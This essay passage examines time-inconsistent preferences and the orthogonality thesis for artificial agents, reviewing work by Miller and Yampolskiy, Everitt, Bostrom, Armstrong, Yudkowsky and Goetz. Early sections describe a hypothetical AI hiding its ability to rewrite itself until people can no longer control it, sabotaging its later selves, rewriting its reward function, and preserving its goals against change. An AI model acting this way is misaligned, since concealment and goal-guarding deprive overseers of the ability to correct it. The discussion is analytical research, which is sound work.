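### What an inconsistent machine might do to its later selves

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, apply this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities about as broad as a person's. Their example is an agent with weights 1/(1+t), where t is the delay in days. On Monday it learns that on Tuesday it can take 16 at once or 30 on Wednesday. On Monday these are worth 8 and 10, but on Tuesday they will be worth 16 and 15. They suggest that the agent change its weights to

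1/(1+t+m),

where m is the number of days since the change. On Tuesday m is 1, so the rewards are worth 8 and 10 again, and the agent waits.

They argue that the agent can't simply accept its later self's different choice, because if it were content with the later weights, those would already be its weights. They also think a machine is likely to begin with inconsistent weights. They say that if its goals emerge unpredictably from its code, its weights will almost certainly be inconsistent, because most discount curves are. If its goals come from human brains, it may inherit human inconsistency. The number of inconsistent curves is weak evidence, because it doesn't show how often any real process would produce each one. Their sounder point is that the ordinary economic definition of rationality doesn't rule out inconsistent weights, since it requires only a complete and transitive ranking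 and choices that follow it.

A machine with such weights might still leave them alone. Its creators might have blocked changes to its goals, or it might dislike changing them. It might hide its ability to change itself until people could no longer control it. Miller and Yampolskiy also imagine a machine racing to claim resources in an expanding universe, where pausing for even a few nanoseconds to edit itself would put some of them permanently out of reach. A more ordinary loss could have a similar effect. An agent with weights 1/(1+t) minds a loss today twice as much as the same loss tomorrow, so it may keep planning to rewrite itself tomorrow.

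Or it might control its later selves by other means. It could take actions that leave them no choice, reduce their intelligence and resources so that they can't escape its plan, or corrupt the information they receive. A sabotaged later self would know what its past self wanted, that the two of them mostly agree, and that its past self was much better at making decisions. It might then follow the old plan because its own judgment had become unreliable.

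Miller and Yampolskiy point out that this strategy fails if the later self may face more situations than the earlier self can give instructions for, and that a weakened self may make bad decisions. An agent that could easily rewrite its weights would therefore have little reason to weaken itself. The danger is greater when the agent has inconsistent weights and its designers have prevented it from changing them, because sabotage may then be its best remaining option. The paper doesn't model this choice or estimate how likely it is. It advises programmers who can choose a machine's utility function to choose a time-consistent one.

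The proposed rewrite also assumes that everyone can agree on how much time has passed. Under relativity, less time passes for a fast traveller than for someone who stays at home. Suppose an agent rewrites its weights and sends a copy to another star. When the copy returns, 20 years have passed at home but only 5 for the traveller. Both can have 10 units now or 11 in a year. The one at home values these at 10/21 and 11/22, or about 0.48 and 0.50, and waits. The traveller values them at 10/6 and 11/7, or about 1.67 and 1.57, and takes the 10 now. Miller and Yampolskiy add that a later self might fly near a black hole to change how much time counts as having passed under its instructions. Two copies with exponential weights would agree after such a trip, because those weights don't depend on the time since the rewrite.

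### The argument for keeping a goal

A machine that rewrites its weights for these reasons is trying to serve the preferences it already has. That aim normally gives an agent a reason to leave its goals alone. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its utility function, and Bostrom later made the same argument.

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) explains the argument with a machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips. Something leads it to wonder whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It judges each choice only by how many paperclips that choice would produce. If it switches goals, its later self will stop making paperclips, so it keeps its goal.

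The machine might switch goals if a more powerful one kidnapped it and ordered it to care about ecosystems. If refusing would mean even fewer paperclips, switching would be the best way to serve its original goal. Someone could put the agent that favours 3026 in the same position by threatening to ruin that year unless the agent stopped caring about 3026. The agent would then have a reason to give up its weights even though they were consistent.

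*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies the argument mathematically. In one of its models, an agent chooses at each step an action in the world and the utility function it will use at the next step. The paper's example is a chess-playing agent that receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. The agent discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

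Suppose a chess-playing agent can change its reward function to one that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and that it would stop playing after the change. Its discount factor is 0.9 and its average reward from playing is 0.6. If it judges the future after the change by the new function, changing is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 and continuing to play is worth 6, so it makes the change. If it judges that future by its present function, changing is worth about 0, so it keeps playing. An agent that uses its present function can also go wrong by failing to foresee that the change will affect its behaviour. It then expects to play equally well either way, so it is indifferent between changing and not changing.

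Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of a change and judges the future by its current utility function. Such an agent may still make changes that leave its behaviour essentially the same, such as speeding up its calculations. But they assume a constant discount factor between 0 and 1, so their result covers only agents whose weights are already consistent. It leaves out the agent with the moving hundred-year limit and agents with a negative time preference.

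*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard 2011) allows many more kinds of weights. Its agents may use any delay-based weights between 0 and 1 with a finite sum, including a weight of 1 up to some fixed delay and 0 beyond it. Hibbard argues that under some usual assumptions such agents won't choose to modify their utility functions. This seems to conflict with the reason the agent had in 2026 to rewrite itself. Hibbard gets his result because his formula for the value of a plan assumes that all later actions will be the best ones by the agent's present weights. An agent with a moving limit that relies on this formula keeps its inconsistent preference because it wrongly expects its later self to use its present weights, and so sees no conflict to remove.

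### The timing problem

Even an agent that foresees everything may have no obligation to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require it to. They dispute one part of the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones.

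Southan and colleagues distinguish means-rationality (instrumental rationality) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The argument for goal preservation relies only on means-rationality. They reply that giving up a goal is not in itself a failure to take the means to any goal the agent has.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints half the wall and doesn't press the button. The next day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she stops. She worked towards the goal while she had it, and stopping doesn't neglect any goal she has now. Southan and colleagues accept that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely. They claim only that dropping it isn't irrational, and they don't predict that machines will drop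 theirs.

Some philosophers interpret the requirement to take the means in a way that seems to help Marian. Way's *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* argues for the wide-scope approach, on which a person must either intend the necessary means to an end or not intend the end. Someone who wants to run a marathon but won't train can meet this requirement by giving up the marathon. Marian meets it on the second day by no longer wanting a blue wall.

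The first day is harder to defend. Marian still wants the wall to be blue that day, and she knows it won't be unless she presses the button. Critics of the timing problem say that pressing the button is therefore a necessary means, just like buying paint, and that she is irrational if she decides not to. Southan and colleagues reply that this means is special because it is the goal itself. They say means-rationality allows Marian to set herself up to fail at something she will no longer be trying to do, since she never fails at a goal while she has it. The critics answer that Marian is irrational because she doesn't take a necessary step while she has the goal, not because she fails, since people can also fail through bad luck.

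The critics seem right about deliberate self-modification. The wide-scope requirement would excuse Marian on the first day if she stopped wanting a blue wall at the moment she declined to press the button. People sometimes change their minds like this. But an agent that rewrites itself has to choose the rewrite beforehand, based on the goal it still has.

Suppose the agent that favours 3026 gives that year a weight of 2 and 2027 a weight of 1. It can build a sea wall that will do 50 units of good in 3026, or rewrite itself to care only about 2027 and hold a festival that will do 60 units of good that year. By its present weights, the sea wall is worth 100 and the festival 60, so the agent can work out before it acts that rewriting itself would lose 40 units. It wants people in 3026 to be safe, and rewriting itself wouldn't make them any safer, even though it wouldn't regret the missing sea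 wall afterwards.

A defender of the timing problem can say that the agent may foresee this loss and still treat it as irrelevant, because the sea wall won't be its goal by then. But an agent that reasons this way cares about 3026 only on the condition that it goes on caring. The main disagreement is over whether that counts as having the goal. Southan understands a goal broadly, as an end an agent intends to bring about, and doesn't assume that a machine must care about its goals the way people care about what they desire. His critics think an agent indifferent to whether its goal comes about doesn't have that goal in the usual sense.

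The timing problem does apply to a fully myopic agent, which gives no weight to anything after the present step. Suppose such an agent wants to make as many paperclips as possible in this step. It can make 10 and keep its goal, or make 10 and become an agent that bakes cakes. Both options are equally good by its present goal, so it has no reason to protect that goal or to get rid of it. If the second option produced 11 paperclips, it would be better.

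However, the myopia has to be extreme. If the agent also cares about the next step, switching to cakes means losing the paperclips it would have made then. Switching is harmless to it only if the next step would be just as good under the new goal, for instance because the agent has no wire and couldn't make paperclips anyway.

An agent can plan to change its behaviour without changing its goal. *Terminal goal vs Intelligence*, an online discussion, includes the case of an agent that makes cups until 2025 and paperclips afterwards. One participant suggests that it may have a single unchanging goal, "cups until 2025, thenceforth paperclips". The agent's behaviour before 2025 can show whether this is right. An agent with the combined goal will start storing wire in 2024, while one that cares only about cups and expects someone to change its goal in 2025 will store clay or try to stop the change.

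### Which preferences last

An agent that looks ahead, judges changes by its present goals and can rewrite itself at little cost will tend to keep any time-consistent weights, whether it weights all times equally, discounts at a constant rate or cares most about the year 3026. If its weights depend on delay and are inconsistent over time, it will tend to replace them with weights tied to dates. A completely myopic agent can stay myopic if nothing disturbs it, but it has no reason to resist a change.

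When the future has no end, consistent preferences aren't always enough to keep an agent from having reason to change itself. The wine's owner has consistent preferences, but it could avoid waiting forever by making itself want to open the bottle in a particular year. It doesn't need to change its general attitude to time, since a device that opened the bottle automatically would work just as well.

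A preference that lasts is not necessarily rational, either. Parfit describes a man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays but minds it as usual when Tuesday comes. If he could rewrite himself on Monday, he would have a reason to stop minding pain on Tuesdays even while he felt it, because his Tuesday self would then no longer upset his plans. He would make his preferences stable by giving up his ordinary concern about present pain, the one part of his attitude to Tuesdays that nobody had criticised.

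If an agent understands itself and could easily change the weights it gives to different times, but keeps them, that is some evidence that they don't lead it to undo its own plans. But the agent used those same weights to decide whether to keep them, so its choice isn't evidence that it has any reason to favour the times it favours. A neutralist would say that an agent responsive to reasons should give up an arbitrary preference for 3026 even though this would be a loss by its present weights, but that is a demand of ends-rationality, not means-rationality.

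## Goals that the orthogonality thesis does not cover

The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible. People often confuse it with claims about which goals are rational, or about which agents someone is likely to build. An agent could keep its preference for the year 3026 forever, and a neutralist could go on calling that preference irrational, but neither fact would count against the thesis. Similarly, a chess program that tries to lose is easy to write, but people are unlikely to build one because hardly anyone wants it.

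### What the defenders claim

Bostrom defends the thesis only as a claim about logical possibility. He also thinks that a machine with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. This engineering claim could be false even if the thesis is true.

Armstrong (2013) defends a narrower thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* because he thinks Bostrom's, "taken literally, is false". He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to check. He argues that highly intelligent agents could exist with more or less any other final goal. For agents that people could build, he says his arguments make this more likely but don't prove it. He therefore defends a weaker claim about those agents, that high intelligence constrains their goals very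 little.

One of his arguments is that anyone who denies that an efficient agent could have a certain goal must also believe that a society that badly wanted to build one would fail, even with a million years and enormous resources. This is hard to believe of an agent that cares only about 3026, since people can already make plans for that year. Another argument uses an Oracle, a superintelligent system that answers questions about the consequences of actions. If someone connects it to an agent of ordinary ability, the two together form a superintelligent agent with the ordinary agent's goal. An agent that cares only about 3026 could ask the Oracle which of the agent's options would do most for the people alive then.

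Armstrong also appeals to AIXI, an idealised program that learns to maximise any reward signal. This argument works less well for distant goals. If the only reward arrives in 3026, AIXI will go a thousand years without learning what earns it. *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, a preprint, raises a more general objection. AIXI's performance depends on which universal Turing machine, a kind of abstract computer, its definition uses, and a bad choice can make it perform arbitrarily badly. This makes AIXI a poor example of an agent that excels at every goal. But the objection would refute the thesis only if the choices of machine that make an agent intelligent also limited its goals.

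In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. According to the weak form, for any tractable goal, meaning one that an agent could work out how to achieve, there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent needs no special defect or complication, so the only difficulty it faces is that of the goal itself. To make this plausible, he imagines aliens who pay people generously for every paperclip. People could easily plan how to make many paperclips, and an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could plan at least as well.

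The aliens could instead pay for each person who will have enough to eat in 3026. People would study soil, seed storage and long-lived institutions. The job would be very hard, but no harder for an agent that cared about 3026 for its own sake. The owner of the wine that improves for ever also passes this test. The owner has no best year to open the bottle, but neither would anyone the aliens paid according to the same values.

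These arguments leave open how often such agents will appear. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers on AI risk for defending the claim that such agents are possible and then reasoning as if intelligence and motivation had almost no relationship in practice. Tarsney (2025) avoids this mistake in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He uses the thesis only to show that making a system intelligent doesn't guarantee any particular final goal. The argument he sets out has a separate premise that it is hard to give a system the right goal, and he isn't sure that premise is true.

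### Bostrom's answer to Parfit

Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis can hold even if Parfit was right that indifference to future Tuesdays is irrational. He says the man in Parfit's example could still have "impeccable instrumental rationality", which is roughly what Bostrom means by intelligence.

This answer saves the thesis by limiting its scope. A neutralist can accept the thesis and still think that the agent that favours 3026 is irrational. The thesis therefore gives no support to Hume's view that preferences are beyond rational criticism. This limit hardly matters for predicting what an agent will do. Yudkowsky points out that an agent able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy, doesn't become less powerful when a philosopher defines intelligence to include having reasonable ends.

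If Parfit's man can be highly intelligent even though he regrets on Tuesday what he planned on Monday, then intelligence, as Bostrom understands it, doesn't require time-consistent preferences. Bostrom also tolerates inconsistent beliefs. A clever bookmaker can exploit someone whose probabilities are inconsistent, but Bostrom notes that an agent loses little if it never meets such a bookmaker or refuses to bet. By this standard, the agent that always cares most about the year a thousand years ahead can be highly intelligent.

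The agent that postpones its job forever is different, because every day it wrongly predicts that it will do the job tomorrow. An agent with the same time preference but better foresight would see that it was going to keep postponing and find a way to get the job done, for instance by committing itself in advance. A highly intelligent agent could therefore have this time preference, but it would not postpone the job forever.

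The strong form of the thesis is harder to reconcile with delay-based weights. Yudkowsky states it for an agent that scores outcomes with a single function. An agent with date-based weights has such a function, but the delay-based thousand-year agent scores outcomes differently every year, so it has to guard against its later selves. Someone the aliens paid to help 3026 wouldn't have this problem. Yudkowsky says that if some goals made it especially hard for an agent to ensure that it kept pursuing them, this would contradict the intuitive claim behind the thesis. Delay-based weights create that difficulty unless the agent rewrites them.

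### Goals about the agent's own reasoning

Some desires make it impossible to say which option an agent should choose. Schwarz's *A desire that thwarts decision theory* considers someone who wants not to maximise expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and standard decision theory recommends an option with the highest expected utility.

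Suppose this person also likes apples, and has to choose between an apple and a banana. The apple is worth 1 to her, and choosing an option that doesn't maximise expected utility is worth 2. The table shows what follows from each assumption about which option maximises expected utility.

| Assumed to maximise expected utility | Value of apple | Value of banana | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple only | 1 | 2 | Banana |
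| Banana only | 3 | 0 | Apple |
| Both | 1 | 0 | Apple |

Each assumption leads to a result that contradicts it. In the first row, for example, the banana gains 2 because it doesn't maximise expected utility, but this gain makes it the better option, so it does maximise expected utility. Schwarz concludes that at least one of the options has no well-defined expected utility.

He thinks the desire doesn't need to be stronger than her other desires for this to happen. If the apple were worth 3, she could consistently choose it, because the banana is worth only 2. But the problem would come back as soon as she had to choose between a banana and a thin slice of apple.

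If an agent's only desire is not to maximise expected utility, all her options must be equally good. If some were better than others, the best would fail to satisfy her desire and a worse one would satisfy it, which would make the worse one better. With all options equal, whatever she does maximises expected utility, so she can never get what she wants.

Tarsney says that expected utility maximisation is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. Schwarz's case doesn't contradict this, because it involves a desire about how the chosen option compares with the others, and in Tarsney's framework the value of an outcome doesn't depend on which other options the agent had. Yudkowsky makes an exception for similar goals, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips. Such goals specify how the agent must think as well as what it must bring about.

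A preference for the year 3026 usually doesn't depend on how the agent reasons. A meal in that year is worth the same to the agent however it compares its options. But a time preference could refer to itself. For example, an agent might be required to give the most weight to whichever year it gives the least weight. If any two years had different weights, the year with the lowest weight would also need the highest, which is impossible. The agent must therefore weight all years equally, which makes it neutral about time.

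Armstrong's own exceptions concern intelligence. One is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself. A Gödel statement is a true sentence that a given consistent system of mathematics can't prove. Each time the agent becomes more intelligent, its target changes to a harder statement, much as the delay-based thousand-year agent gets a new favourite year every year.

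An agent that wants to be far less efficient is another exception, much like Bostrom's mind that wants to be stupid. Armstrong adds that it's hard to see how such an agent could have become intelligent. But the goal is easier to combine with high intelligence if it concerns a distant date. An agent that cares only about being stupid in 3026 has good reason to stay intelligent until then, so that it survives and nobody interferes.

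### Impossible goals and limited minds

Yudkowsky says that nobody, even if offered a large payment, could pursue the goal of making the number of apples on a table both odd and even. Armstrong, however, allows agents to have logically impossible goals. One of his examples is disproving modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer B from A and "if A, then B". An agent with this goal would soon realise that it needed to show that classical logic is inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do.

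Such a goal can guide an agent only if the agent can find something that might advance it. An agent that cares only about the last day of history can prepare for that day if it thinks that time might end. If it's certain that time has no end, every possible history is equally good to it, and it has no reason to do one thing rather than another.

Other goals make sense but are too demanding for a simple agent. Bostrom mentions that complicated goals take up memory, and that an agent may not really have a goal unless the goal is connected to its decisions. He calls the three constraints on his thesis weak, but *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?* (Cannon, 2012) argues that at least two of them are strong. One participant in the discussion of the LessWrong post *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* goes further and says that the thesis is dead, because some goals don't fit into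 a simple model of the world.

Caring about 3026 is a goal of this kind. A thermostat can't represent the year. A machine that can represent dates but can't predict anything beyond next week can't use the goal to choose between actions, because as far as it can tell, they are all equally good for 3026. It might have a reason to drop the goal, since Bostrom points out that an agent may delete part of its utility function if storing that part takes more resources than its likely usefulness justifies. Limited intelligence therefore limits how far ahead an agent can care in practice. This counts against the claim that any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence, but not against Armstrong's version, which covers only highly intelligent agents.

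### Whether moral knowledge would change the goal

Some philosophers think that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover moral truths, as it discovers mathematical ones, and that fully understanding a moral truth moves an agent to act on it. On this view, if it is a moral truth that all times matter equally, such an agent would stop favouring 3026.

Bostrom suggests several ways his thesis could survive this. An agent might have a desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Its mind might be so alien that it contains nothing like a belief or a desire. It might also lack a faculty needed to fully understand moral facts.

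Yudkowsky argues that a paperclip maximiser needs to answer only factual questions, such as how many paperclips a plan would produce. It could predict exactly what people would say about right and wrong without using any of it to make decisions. He considers the objection that the same style of argument would show that a brilliant mind could believe that 2 + 2 = 5. He replies that a mind's preferences can vary without affecting its predictions about the physical world, and that there is no similar reason to think it could get arithmetic wrong without making those predictions worse. For example, an agent that favours 3026 can still count the bricks for its sea wall correctly, while one that thinks 2 + 2 = 5 may miscount them.

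If understanding the moral truth necessarily moves everyone who understands it, then an agent that understands it and isn't moved at all is impossible. A defender of the thesis therefore can't reply that moral knowledge affects only which goals are likely and leaves every goal possible.

The reply also fails against philosophers who think that morality is part of being an agent. Armstrong discusses Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must act in accordance with other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. If Gewirth is right, no agent can starve people today to feed people in 3026, though it might still care more about 3026 in other ways. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin summarises a related argument by Christine Korsgaard, which he calls influential but controversial. She starts from the claim that all rational agents, whatever their goals,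 have a reason to value their own capacity for having goals. The agent that favours 3026 can accept this, since it needs that capacity to finish its work, but it would resist her further conclusion that being an agent involves a commitment to morality.

To answer these philosophers, a defender of the thesis has to reject their arguments or claim that the agent doesn't fully understand morality. If moral understanding helps an agent predict and influence people, the second reply implies that the agent is less intelligent in Bostrom's own sense. Yudkowsky expects no such loss of intelligence, because he thinks the agent could predict people's moral judgments without sharing them. The two sides disagree about whether moral understanding involves more than predicting these judgments, and about whether an agent needs anything more to be effective.

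### Whether intelligence comes with values

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that knowledge and values can't be separated in practice. Living things evolved to notice what mattered for their survival. An animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids poison without working out the consequences of eating it. Heylighen thinks values filter countless possibilities in this way, so that an agent can attend to the few that deserve it.

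Without such filters, an agent would have too many options to consider. A game of chess with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30^60 possible sequences, or about 4 × 10^88. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2000 forms. Heylighen concludes that an agent that judged every option by a single utility function could never finish its calculations. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, avoid this problem by learning from human writing which continuations are plausible. He argues that they absorb human values in the process, and that the orthogonality thesis therefore doesn't apply to them.

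Heylighen also says that strict utility maximisation is physically impossible in a complicated world, so his argument concerns which agents are possible, at least for real machines. A claim only about how evolution and training usually work would not threaten the thesis, because a different process could still produce a different agent. The best reply to Heylighen is that an agent can pursue a single goal without examining every option. Chess programs are designed only to win, and they use rules of thumb to ignore most sequences of moves. Heylighen objects that such rules depend on knowledge of a particular kind of problem and don't obviously carry over to others. Even so, an agent can need filters without valuing them for their own sake. An agent that favours 3026 could attend to food and danger in order to survive, without caring about either as an end.

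Heylighen's argument is stronger about learning. An animal finds out within seconds whether a berry is bitter, but an agent that cares only about the year 3026 can't check for a thousand years whether its plans worked. It would have to learn from earlier results, such as whether its seeds survive ten years in storage, and trust that these predict later ones well.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts that an intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible but denies that competition would favour one. It argues that agents that value intelligence and keeping their options open will tend to beat agents with narrow goals. A paperclip maximiser has to keep translating "paperclip" into new terms as its picture of the world changes, and it has to resist changes to itself that would make it more competitive. The essay admits that an agent with a narrow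 goal might win early and then suppress all its rivals, but adds that staying in control would still take a lot of intelligence. One commenter doubts that selection favours intelligence, since ants do very well without much of it.

Selection might even favour an agent that cares only about the distant future. Suppose one agent reinvests everything until 3026 and grows by 3 per cent a year, while another spends some of its resources on the present and grows by 2 per cent. If they start at the same size, the first will be about 2.7 times as large as the second after a century and more than 17,000 times as large after a thousand years. In 3026 it will have no further reason to save, and its advantage may disappear. Impatient agents may keep growing too. Bostrom considers an agent that discounts exponentially and so places almost no value now on resources it would gain in 100 million years. He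 argues that it would still plan to collect them, because it discounts the effort of collecting them just as heavily.

Pursuing a goal among other people may also teach an agent to behave well. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, another LessWrong post, accepts that an agent's final goal may have nothing to do with morality, but doubts that the same is true of how it pursues that goal. The agent that favours 3026 would need a lot of help over a thousand years, so it would have reason to keep its promises. However, Bostrom warns that an agent that cooperates only because cooperation is useful will stop when something else serves its goal better. This agent might stop in 3026, because it will not need anyone's help after that.

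The way people train AI systems may rule out some goals that are possible in principle. In the comments on Arbital's copy of Yudkowsky's article, *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objects to readers who are 99 per cent confident in the thesis. According to the article, he takes seriously the possibility that only some goals would remain stable in powerful AI systems, perhaps because people can reliably train a system only on what its sensors detect. Armstrong uses "incompleteness" for the claim that large classes of goals are out of reach in this way, and finds it more plausible than the claim that all superintelligent systems would end up with the same few goals.

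Concern for the year 3026 would be among the goals at risk, since no sensor today can detect anything about that year. Designers could reward a system for forecasts that 3026 will go well, but it might then learn to care about the forecasts rather than the year itself.

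## Choose weights that do not neglect the far future

Designers who could give an agent a lasting concern for the year 3026 would still have to decide how much weight to give every other year. Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed a similar choice in his essay *Against Discount Rates*, published on 21 January 2008. According to a summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Against Discount Rates* (MinibearRex, 2011), the essay argues that people shouldn't care less about the future than about the present. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed, and a second dispute followed on LessWrong in 2011.

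### Five per cent a year

Yudkowsky objected only to pure time preference. He accepted that interest, inflation and the risk of catastrophe can make later resources less valuable. But he thought it was discrimination, much like racial discrimination, to treat one family's need for clean water in 2008 as 5 per cent more important than an equally poor family's need in 2009.

A small yearly discount becomes enormous over long periods. If each year has 0.95 times the weight of the year before, a year a century from now has a weight of 0.95^100, or about 0.0059. An agent with these weights would accept the torture of 168 people a century from now to save one person from torture today. At 4,490 years, the number of people reaches a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros). The discounted-utility formula divides by 1.05 each year instead of multiplying by 0.95, so the number after a century is 131, but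 the argument is the same.

Yudkowsky suspected that people accept such rates because they belong to the favoured generation, so he asked them to apply the rate to the past as well. A 5 per cent rate gives 1600 about 1.2 billion times the weight of 2008. Someone with this preference would burn 1.2 billion people alive in 2008 to save Giordano Bruno, who died at the stake in 1600.

He rejected every non-exponential discount curve because it would lead an agent to undo its own plans. If exponential discounting is absurd and all other discounting is inconsistent, only equal weights remain. But this argument overlooks weights attached to dates, which stay consistent whatever curve they follow. As Rasmusen (2008) argues in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, the inconsistency comes from measuring time relative to the present.

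Hanson defended discounting in *For Discount Rates* by pointing to how people behave. Many of the dead wanted later generations to remember and honour them, and people can still give them this, but do little of it. Hanson thought that people at different times really disagree about how to use resources, and suggested deals in which people now invest for future generations, who revere them in return. Such deals would be as hard to enforce as those between an agent's successive selves.

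He also appealed to interest rates. At 5 per cent, 100 dollars invested today grows to about 13,150 dollars in a century. A project that costs 100 dollars now and gives people in a century less than 13,150 dollars' worth of benefits is therefore worse for them than investing the 100 dollars on their behalf. This is a good reason to compare projects using an interest rate, but it applies equally to someone who weights all times the same. The evidence about behaviour doesn't settle the question either, because Yudkowsky's claim was about how much people should care.

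### A galaxy discounted at the market rate

Phil Goetz argued in *Rationalists don't care about the future* (2011) that standard assumptions about rational choice imply that the far future doesn't matter. He found this conclusion alarming and asked readers for a convincing way to avoid it.

In his model, a civilisation starts at the centre of the galaxy and expands at the speed of light. The galaxy is a flat disc 100,000 light years across, and its 100 billion stars thin out steadily towards the edge. Every star the civilisation holds produces the same value each year, since physics limits what anyone can do with a given amount of matter. After t years, the civilisation holds

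120·t² − 0.0016·t³ stars.

That comes to about 12,000 stars after 10 years, 1.2 million after 100 years, and the whole galaxy after 50,000 years.

Goetz took his discount rate from investment returns, which he said double an investor's money roughly every ten years. A year t years away then has a weight of e^(−at), with a = 0.0693, which halves every ten years. The t³ term hardly matters in the first few centuries, so the weighted value of year t is close to 120·t²·e^(−at).

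Growth wins at first. The weighted value is 6,000 in year 10, 12,000 in year 20 and 13,500 in year 30. After that the discount wins, and the value falls to 9,400 in year 50, 1,200 in year 100 and less than 5 in year 200. If we add up the weighted value from year T onwards and divide it by the total, the share that comes after year T is

e^(−aT) · (1 + aT + (aT)²/2).

About 97 per cent of the value comes after the first 10 years, 3 per cent after the first 100, and 2 parts in 10^27 after the first 1,000.

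Goetz's post gives 3.3 per cent as the share of value that comes after the first 10 years, but this is the share from the first 10 years. Without the factor of 120, his formula gives 6,006 for the whole future and 5,805 for everything after year 10. He mistook the 5,805 for the value of the first ten years, which is about 200. One commenter found the mistake and checked the result with several programs, but Goetz didn't accept the correction. He thought about half the value should come in the first ten years because the weight halves every ten years. That would be right if the civilisation stayed the same size, but between years 10 and 20 it grows from 12,000 stars to 48,000 while the weight only halves.

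The correction undermines some of Goetz's conclusions. He wrote that a discounting agent need not consider expanding beyond its own planet. In his model, a single star is worth 14.4 if the civilisation keeps it for ever, while expansion is worth about 720,000, or 50,000 times as much. Goetz told one commenter that expansion takes resources from other uses, but those uses would have to be extraordinarily valuable to make up the difference. He also wrote that the extinction of all life hardly matters to such an agent. Extinction in year 1,000 would destroy almost none of the total value, but extinction in year 30 would destroy about two thirds of it, so the agent would have strong reason to prevent that.

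His main conclusion, that the far future barely counts, is correct for this discount rate. Expansion limited by the speed of light cannot keep up with exponential discounting forever. But how many years matter depends on the rate. If the weights halved about every 260 years instead of every ten, half of the value would come after the first thousand years.

Goetz also considered minds that run 100 times faster than human ones. If their weights halve every ten years of experienced time, only 2 parts in 10^27 of the value comes after the first ten calendar years. But another commenter pointed out a strange consequence of discounting by experienced time. An agent could have itself frozen while others settled the galaxy, and wake up to a vast civilisation without experiencing any delay.

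The choice of rate is a weaker part of the argument. Market returns don't reveal a pure time preference, because some investors may prefer early money only for the interest it earns. Those investors will stop discounting when growth stops, as it eventually must in Goetz's model. In *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change*, Kelleher (2024) examines four reasons economists have given for tying discount rates to market interest rates. He thinks philosophers have correctly criticised three but have misunderstood the fourth.

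Goetz answered in advance that when people's feelings conflict with their utility calculations, the feelings are usually wrong. That would be a good reply if he had an independent way to find out their utility functions, but a utility function is supposed to summarise a person's preferences, and a strong wish to prevent extinction is one of them. If a discount rate inferred from investments conflicts with that wish, the mistake may be in the inference.

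### What rational agents may care about

Yudkowsky replied that rational agents "get to care about whatever the hell they want". Goetz partly agreed. He wrote that if an agent said it cared more about the universe in a thousand years than about the universe tomorrow, he would have "no firm basis for saying that's not rational". The thousand-year agent in the first section comes from this exchange.

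Goetz didn't think the concession mattered much, because he doubted that anyone would build such an agent. He also claimed that the agent wouldn't have a time-discounting function. But he himself said that a discounting function describes how much an agent cares about the state of the world at each time, and that it may be constant. By that description, the thousand-year agent has a discounting function, though not one that always falls.

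He then asked why Yudkowsky had written an essay about how to discount if rational agents may have any attitude to time. Part of the answer is that Yudkowsky's charge of discrimination is moral, so he can consistently say that a discounting agent is rational and that nobody should build one. His other charge, that most discount curves lead an agent to work against its later selves, is about rationality. It conflicts with his reply unless he meant only preferences that an agent can pursue consistently.

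Goetz saw three options for someone building an agent with time weights. The agent could discount exponentially and neglect the future, use hyperbolic or other inconsistent weights, or weight all times equally and "probably end up killing lots of humans". One commenter objected that he had left out weights on a fixed schedule. Another thought that many people would choose such a schedule if they could bind their descendants, because they care more about their own generation than about later ones but hardly distinguish between people 100 and 101 generations away.

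### Comparing the weights

We can compare weights by the agent's effective horizon, the time within which half of its remaining time weight falls. The table gives this horizon for five sets of weights, both when the agent starts and 900 years later. In the last row, k is the number of the year, counted from a fixed date.

| Weights | Consistent? | Horizon at the start | Horizon after 900 years | Main failure |
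|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 10 years | Yes | 10 years | 10 years | Almost ignores later centuries |
| Equal for 1,000 years from a fixed date, then 0 | Yes | 500 years | 50 years | Accepts any disaster after the cut-off |
| Equal for the next 1,000 years, then 0 | No | 500 years | 500 years | Undoes its own plans |
| Equal for ever | Yes | No finite horizon | No finite horizon | The future can outweigh the present |
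| 1/(k(k+1)) | Yes | 1 year | About 900 years | Impatient at first, and totals may be infinite |

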